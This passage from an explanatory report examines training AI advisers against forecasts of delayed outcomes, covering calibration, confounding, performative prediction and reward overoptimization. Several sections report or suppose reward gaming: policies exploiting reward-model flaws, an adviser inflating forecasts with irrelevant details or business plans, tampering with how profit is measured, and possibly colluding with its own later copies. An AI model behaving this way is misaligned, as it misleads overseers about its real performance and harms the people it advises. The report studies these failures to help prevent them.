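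| Credit with the reliability weight | 51.75 | 49.12 |

On both benchmarks, about two thirds of the gain came from adjusting the credit according to the critic's reliability. Liu and colleagues could update that weight throughout training because every attempt soon ended in success or failure. A developer training the bakery adviser could use the same formula, but would have to calculate the Brier score for one-year forecasts from forecasts made at least a year earlier.

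### Rewarding advice by later satisfaction

Levy (2026), in *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, proposes using predicted outcomes to reward the advice that people already ask chatbots for. Developers currently train models to give answers that experts agree on or that users like. Levy suggests rewarding advice according to whether the user would later be happy to have followed it. For factual questions, the reward could depend on a prediction of the future consensus.

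In the bakery example, the forecaster's question would become "If the owner follows this recommendation, will they be glad a year later that they did?" This covers things the accounts leave out, such as longer working hours or time away from the family. It would also work for decisions with no financial result, such as whether to move to another city.

Levy has not trained an adviser in this way. The latest versions of Levy's forecaster were trained partly on personal questions of the form "If I do X, will I regret it?" and on questions from Metaculus tournaments. These versions seemed to do better than earlier ones on 100 later Metaculus questions. That result is little evidence of how well they predict regret, and it doesn't show that the personal questions helped, because the training mixture also changed in other ways.

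Later satisfaction would be harder to use as an outcome than profit or listening time. An owner who opens a second shop and makes a small profit may be glad, without learning that a delivery van would have earned more. People also differ in how readily they regret a decision, and those who answer a survey a year later may not be typical. A developer could reduce these problems by randomly giving similar users different advice and asking all of them the same question later. The answers would show which advice left people more satisfied on average, and the developer could use them to train and test the forecaster. But even a forecaster that predicted those answers well might be a poor reward once an adviser had learned to exploit its errors.

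## What happens when a policy is optimized against forecasts

On ordinary questions, a forecaster's overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. This stops when its forecasts are used as rewards, because training makes the adviser repeat whatever earned the highest forecasts, and those are more often too high than too low. A forecaster that is accurate on average can therefore be a poor source of rewards. Real outcomes can correct its errors, but a one-year forecast can't be corrected until a year later, when the adviser has already changed.

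### Choosing the highest forecast

Suppose the adviser writes 16 recommendations for one bakery. The true value of each is the real chance that profit will rise if the owner follows it. These values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and so do the forecaster's errors, which are independent of the true values. If both follow a normal distribution, the forecasts have a standard deviation of

√(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.141.

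On average, the highest of 16 values from a normal distribution lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the top forecast is about 1.77 × 0.141 = 0.25 above average. But true differences account for only half of the variance in the forecasts, so the true value of the top recommendation is only about 0.125 above average. Picking the top forecast tends to pick one with a large positive error, even though the forecaster has no general tendency to be too high.

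A calibrated forecaster removes this bias by halving each forecast's distance from the average to allow for its own errors. Its top forecast is then 0.125 above average, which matches the true value. Halving does not change the order of the recommendations, so the adviser still learns to prefer the same one. Someone who knew the true values could have picked a recommendation about 0.177 above average.

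The correct shrinkage factor is

variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of errors),

which is 0.01/0.02 = 0.5 in the example. Training the adviser changes both variances. As the adviser learns to avoid bad recommendations, the remaining ones become closer in true value, and errors account for more of the differences between their forecasts. The adviser may also start to write recommendations of a kind the forecaster has rarely seen, for which its errors are larger. The table shows what happens if the forecaster keeps halving.

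| Recommendations | Spread of true values | Spread of errors | Correct factor | Top forecast, above average | Its true value, above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| More alike in quality | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Unfamiliar to the forecaster | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

After either change, the forecast gain is two and a half times the real gain. The forecaster hasn't changed, but it was calibrated on advice that the adviser no longer gives. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same weakness in a simpler procedure, which generates N answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. The procedure is open to exploitation when the reward model is accurate only on typical answers.

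Some reward errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same amount to every answer's correct reward leaves the ranking correct. Other errors slow training without ruining it. Suppose the average reward is 0.50, the best recommendation earns 0.70, and a bad one with a true value of 0.40 earns 0.55. Because 0.55 is above average, training can make the bad recommendation more likely, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that the policy can then stall near it.

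A better forecaster would make fewer such errors, but it could hardly avoid them all. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a predictive model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that is actually better. The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. It also derives a "safe horizon" within which a policy can avoid a more loosely defined form of exploitation.

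### Which errors affect decisions

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) defines calibration by the decisions people base on forecasts. In its example, a company sells predictions of skin disease to hospitals with different treatments and costs. The hospitals need to know whether they can act on the predictions as if they were correct.

In the bakery example, suppose a second shop earns the owner $20,000 if it succeeds and loses $30,000 if it fails. Opening it is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 60%. If the forecaster gives each of 100 proposed shops a 70% chance, the owners should expect a total gain of 70 × $20,000 − 30 × $30,000 = $500,000. If only 55 of the shops succeed, the owners lose a total of $250,000. But if the forecaster gives a 10% chance to proposals that really have a 20% chance of success, the error costs nothing, because the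 owners are right to reject them either way.

A forecaster is decision-calibrated for a set of decision-makers if

average of loss(ŷ, d(p)) = average of loss(y, d(p))

for every loss function and decision rule in the set. Here p is the forecast, d is the rule that turns it into an action, y is the real outcome, and ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn with the probabilities in the forecast. The left side is the loss that the decision-maker expects from the forecasts, and the right side is the loss that actually follows.

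Zhao and colleagues prove that a decision-maker in the set cannot do better on average by adopting a rule designed for someone else's losses, and that the decision-maker knows the average loss in advance. The second guarantee is useful because outcomes often arrive late or never. If each decision-maker has a limited number of actions, this kind of calibration needs far less data than calibrating every possible forecast separately. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) describes a related measure, the payoff that people lose by trusting a miscalibrated forecaster. In the example with 55 successes, each owner loses $2,500, since staying out would have cost nothing.

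These guarantees are weaker when the forecaster supplies rewards. They apply to the average over a fixed population of cases, and training the adviser changes that population. They also cover only decision rules that use the forecast alone, whereas the adviser writes the text that the forecaster reads.

For example, suppose the forecaster overrates recommendations that come with a detailed business plan by 10 percentage points and underrates those without one by 10 points. Among recommendations with a forecast of 70%, those with plans succeed 60% of the time and those without succeed 80% of the time. If the two groups are the same size, 70% succeed overall and the forecaster looks calibrated. But the adviser can raise any forecast by 20 points by adding a plan. Once it learns to always add one, recommendations with a forecast of 70% succeed only 60% of the time.

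### The effect of an action

A reward should measure how much an action improves the outcome. The answer to "If the owner opens a second shop, will profit rise?" may instead reflect which bakeries tend to open second shops. Suppose 100 bakeries have growing sales and 100 have flat sales, and 80 of the growing bakeries and 20 of the others open a second shop. Profit rises at 80% of the growing bakeries and 30% of the others, whether or not they open a second shop. Profit therefore rises at 70% of the bakeries that open a second shop and 40% of those that do not, even though the second shop has no effect.

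A forecaster that reads the bakery's accounts can correct for sales growth. But the condition in the question can also suggest facts missing from the accounts, such as that the owner found a good location or that a bank agreed to a loan. An accurate answer would include the benefit of those facts, and the adviser would earn a reward for that benefit.

FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* gives an extreme example. The company asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance that AI would cause a disaster with over $1 billion in damage. The model's forecast was about 62% if the United States legislated a pause on training the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it did not. It put the chance of a pause at 1.5% and reasoned that Congress would probably pass one only after some great shock, which would also make a disaster more likely. It did not attribute the higher risk to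 the pause itself. These may be good forecasts, but using them as a reward would teach a policy adviser to oppose the pause for a bad reason.

FutureSearch tries to avoid such answers by forecasting only near, hard-to-reverse decisions made by one specific person who supplies the background. The forecaster imagines advising that person face to face and forecasts the outcome of each option, including how other people will react. An owner about to sign a lease fits these conditions fairly well. The company's evidence that the method works is its own reading of the forecaster's explanations, with no comparison against measured effects.

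Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions around late 2025 and found AI systems significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement, but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. They suggested approaching the causal question by adding more conditions, such as the state of the economy before an election. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, which is too many for people to forecast but feasible for an AI system. This approach still leaves out any cause that nobody thought to include.

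Nobody can replay a real bakery's year under different advice, so researchers at the institute use Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilizations build cities, trade and fight. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) saved games, either switched a civilization's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and let the games continue. All nine models forecast the altered games better, on average, when told about the change, but their scores improved by only 0.013 to 0.062. Lee and colleagues present this as a demonstration of the method, not a full test.

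Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, ran a larger test with eleven models and 475 game worlds. For each change, they ran the game with and without it and compared the real effect with the effect the model predicted. Their score for the size of effects is

1 − (total error in the predicted effects ÷ total size of the real effects).

Predicting no effect scores 0 and a perfect prediction scores 1. If the real effects are +10 and −5 and a model predicts +25 and −5, its total error is 15, the same as if it had predicted no effect, so it scores 1 − 15/15 = 0.

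| Forecaster | Ordinary forecasts (0 = extending the trend) | Size of effects (0 = predicting no effect) | Direction of effects (0 = chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | −0.25 | 0.16 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | −0.35 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | −0.08 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | −0.60 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

All eleven models scored below zero on predicting the size of effects in the main setting, though most predicted the direction better than chance. Models that were better at ordinary forecasting tended to be less bad at predicting effects, with a correlation of about 0.7 across the eleven. Giving Sol a manual on the game's rules and regularities helped much more, but no comparable manual exists for decisions like opening a second bakery.

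The models' main fault was overreaction. Li and colleagues included placebo changes, which had little or no real effect, and the models changed their forecasts about as much for these as for the real changes. An adviser could exploit this by adding irrelevant details to its recommendations. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found that irrelevant details could also make forecasts about share returns ten times as inconsistent, measured by a bettor's guaranteed profit.

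Li and colleagues also tested whether good forecasters give good advice. A game-playing agent revised its plans with advice from one of four models, and the researchers compared the results with those of plans it had reviewed alone. Advice from Sol and Opus raised the civilization's score by 1.40 and 1.28 points, but advice from Kimi K3, the best ordinary forecaster of the four, lowered it by 0.66. Four advisers are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is a reason not to choose a reward model by its forecasting record alone.

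High overall accuracy can also hide poor forecasts of rare cases. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable models gave worse forecasts of the range of outcomes for quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly collapse. An adviser rewarded according to such a model's forecasts could learn to recommend rapid expansion, because the forecasts would understate the risk of collapse.

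### Forecasts that change the outcome

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) studies forecasts that influence what they predict. The paper defines a correct forecast as one that matches what happens after people react to it. Some questions have no correct forecast. Suppose a government imposes social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above 50% then prevents the outbreak, and a lower forecast allows it.

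The problem disappears if the forecaster predicts the outcome once with distancing and once without it, because neither forecast depends on what the government decides. This works only if the forecast affects the outcome through the decision alone. A forecast of profit from a second shop wouldn't meet this condition if the bank saw it and offered a cheaper loan. The adviser can also change outcomes by persuading many people. If thirty bakeries in one town open second shops on its advice, the forecaster's profit estimates will be too high, because it learned them when few bakeries did so.

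Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can fail even when the forecasts are conditional, because only the forecast for the chosen action is scored. Suppose the owner can either open a second shop, which has a 50% chance of raising profit, or buy a delivery van, which has a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the owner opens the shop, and the expected Brier penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it reports 5% for the shop but still 10% for the van, the owner buys the van, and the expected penalty is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The forecaster gets a better score by steering the owner to a worse option whose failure is easier to predict, and its false forecast for the shop is never tested.

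This incentive does not arise when the forecaster trains on old questions, because its answers cannot change what people did. It could arise when the developer scores the forecasts that helped choose the advice. The developer can remove it by waiting until the outcome is known, then asking the forecaster the question again with only the original documents. Forecasts for rejected options would still go unchecked, unless the developer sometimes chose the advice at random.

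### Policies that exploit learned rewards

Nobody has published a test that trained an adviser for months against one-year forecasts and then checked it against the outcomes. The closest evidence comes from policies trained against other learned rewards. Researchers use the term "overoptimization" for cases where a policy's reward keeps rising while its true performance falls. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment that used a fixed model in place of human judges, so the researchers could measure the true reward exactly. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward rose and then fell.

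*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports the same pattern in a policy rewarded by a medical rubric. For the first 240 training steps, both the reward and the score on a separate, harder medical test improved. The test score then peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the reward kept rising to 72%. By step 600, the policy was worse than at step 240. In a similar experiment with science questions, the score on a separate test fell 22 points from its peak.

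Optimization can exploit a trivial flaw. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy apologized more and more until its training collapsed. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a prompt change that raised a score for the quality of a model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the expected wording, but the model became no more precise at its real task, finding defects.

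A reward model's accuracy in ordinary tests does not reliably predict whether a policy will exploit it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that reward models that reason before scoring consistently did better in validation tests than those that score directly. This advantage shrank, and often reversed, once developers trained a policy against the models.

Overall results can improve while one kind of failure becomes more common. *CriticHack* (2026) found this in robots trained on a reward model that judged images. The robots completed more tasks but also failed more often in one particular way. Both measurements came from the simulator and did not depend on the reward. Similarly, a bakery adviser could raise its clients' average profit while bankrupting more of them.

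The paper predicts which faults will grow from a standard formula. Developers often penalize a policy for drifting from its original version. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy under it produces an answer with a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp(reward/β).

Suppose 2% of the original adviser's recommendations have a fault that raises their forecasts by 0.20 and makes no other difference. With a penalty of β = 0.10, optimization multiplies the odds of the fault by e² ≈ 7.4, so it appears in about 13% of recommendations. With β = 0.05, the factor is e⁴ ≈ 55 and the share is about 53%. The forecaster's error is the same in both cases, so the increase from 13% to 53% comes from the weaker penalty.

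*Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a similar problem in SMB Bench, a simulated wholesale business that runs for 90 days. Bansal et al. first tried optimizing daily measures of how well the buyer restocked single items. These scores improved, but profit over the 90 days fell. Purchases that looked good individually could add delivery fees, leave old stock unsold and use up cash needed for other items.

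Arun calls recursive forecasting, in which a model predicts its own next forecast until the real outcome arrives, "pretty fragile to optimization pressure". A policy rewarded for a distant outcome may learn to tamper with how that outcome is measured. For example, the bakery adviser could recommend postponing repairs until the thirteenth month or moving costs into the next year's accounts. The forecaster might correctly predict that the reported profit would rise, so better forecasts would not prevent the tampering. The model may also cooperate with later copies of itself to make high scores easier to get, though Arun is unsure how serious this concern is.

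### Results that arrive 52 versions late

The main reply to these problems is that real outcomes will eventually expose the errors. If the adviser learns to exploit business plans, the accounts will show that plans do not raise profit, and the developer can retrain the forecaster on those accounts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimization, though each round helps less. But people can compare a chatbot's latest answers within days, whereas the developer would have to wait a year for a bakery's accounts before each retraining.

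Suppose the developer updates the adviser every week. By the time the first version's results arrive, the developer has made 52 updates, and the current version may no longer give the same advice. If the adviser begins to exploit a fault in week 10, the first accounts to reveal it arrive in week 62. The developer then retrains the forecaster and the adviser, and learns in week 114 whether the repair worked. An adviser with 1,000 clients a week would advise 52,000 clients from the time the fault began until it was discovered.

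*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) analyses how much such delays hurt a system that learns only from real results. It measures regret, which is how much less total reward the learner gets than the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If outcomes follow fixed probabilities, the delay adds an amount to the regret that depends mainly on how many results are outstanding, because the learner makes uninformed decisions for a while and then catches up. If outcomes can change in any way, including the worst possible one, the delay multiplies the regret.

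Their method for the second case runs several copies of an ordinary learner. Each copy makes one decision and then waits for its result before making another. With weekly decisions and a delay of 52 weeks, this takes 53 copies, each of which learns from about one result a year. If an ordinary learner's regret after n decisions is at most f(n), the combined regret with a constant delay of τ is at most

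(τ + 1) × f(n/(τ + 1)).

For many learning methods, f(n) grows roughly in proportion to √n, so the bound increases by a factor of √53 ≈ 7.3. For ten years of weekly decisions, this raises the bound from about 23 to about 166 units.

These results suggest when correction will work, although they do not cover an adviser that learns from forecasts while it waits. If the adviser and the bakery trade change slowly, old results remain useful and the delay is mostly a problem at the start. An adviser that keeps finding new faults in the forecaster is closer to the harder case, because each correction addresses behaviour that the adviser has already stopped.

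### Making late corrections more useful

A developer can use the forecast as a provisional reward and replace it with the true reward when the result arrives. Suppose the forecaster gave four recommendations 0.62, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.35, and the owner followed the first. If profit does not rise, the first reward changes from 0.62 to 0. But a single result is noisy, and the other three recommendations never get a true reward, so it is better to collect many results and retrain the forecaster on them. The developer can then restore a copy of the adviser saved a year earlier and repeat the 52 updates without further waiting, because the improved forecasts are available at once.

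The results should come from a random sample of the advice. A developer who used only accounts that owners volunteered would miss many bakeries that had closed. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) treats a calibration audit as estimating the calibration error to within a chosen margin, using randomly sampled forecasts and their outcomes. If the adviser's recommendations are forecast to succeed 70% of the time but succeed only 60% of the time, about 170 independent results would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

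A recession could produce the same gap without any exploitation. To rule this out, the developer could randomly assign some owners to the original adviser and compare the two groups over the same year. Detecting a difference between success rates of 70% and 60% takes about 350 owners in each group. This comparison also measures the effect of the advice directly, so it does not depend on whether the forecaster models causes correctly. The result still takes a year and applies to the version of the adviser that the owners used.

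Slower changes to the adviser make that result more relevant. With quarterly updates, the adviser would change only four times before the first results arrive. How far it moves matters more than the number of updates, since four large updates can change it as much as 52 small ones. The developer could therefore use the drift penalty described above to limit how far the adviser moves from the last version with known results. Joulani and colleagues cite an earlier result that, in some settings with delayed feedback, a standard learning method achieves the best possible rate of improvement if it is slowed down enough. However, an adviser that changes more slowly also takes longer to adopt good advice.

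The developer can also lower the reward for unfamiliar recommendations. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty that is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. For example, a familiar recommendation with a forecast of 0.58 and a penalty of 0.02 would earn 0.56, while an unusual one with a forecast of 0.62 and a penalty of 0.10 would earn 0.52. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* cites a proof that a policy can succeed with such pessimistic estimates where it would fail with unadjusted ones, provided the training data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. However, an unusual recommendation that is better will lose out until the developer has tried it and seen the results.

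### Practising in a simulated business

A simulator can produce a year's results in minutes and replay the same year with different decisions. In *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to generate video of what a robot's movements would lead to, then used this model as a simulator to train the robot's policy. This raised success rates on real robots by 24 to 30%. Errors in this kind of simulator show up quickly because a robot's attempt at a task is short.

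In Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesaler, the consequences of decisions take longer to appear. The buyer orders fruit and vegetables each morning for 90 days. If a restaurant does not receive its full order, it may order less over the following weeks, and paying for emergency supplies leaves less cash for later stock. Only 3 of 16 leading models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per quarter. The models often failed to act on what they had noticed. In 323 quarters in which customers reacted to shortages, the models connected falling orders with their own missed deliveries 69 times, but protected all their customers within three days only 12 times.

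The researchers then used the simulator to train Qwen3.8-27B. They restored saved games to a morning between day 60 and day 85 and had the model finish each quarter four times, with the same future events in every run. A run earned a reward of 1 if its final profit beat the original game's and 0 otherwise. The rewards were based on actual results within the simulation, and the four runs could be compared fairly because they started from the same position.

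On a business not used in training, the trained model lost an average of $4,495 per quarter and the untrained one lost $5,984. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could easily be chance. The change in behaviour was clearer. The trained model withdrew its protection from customers about once per quarter, down from 5.8 times before training, and lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, down from three.

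The simulator's rules are themselves a forecast of how customers and suppliers behave. Bansal and colleagues based them on public data and conversations with wholesalers, but all six simulated businesses share the same rules for how customers react to shortages. If real restaurants are more forgiving of shortages than these rules assume, a model trained in the simulator will spend too much on preventing them, and the developer will learn this only from a real wholesaler's accounts.
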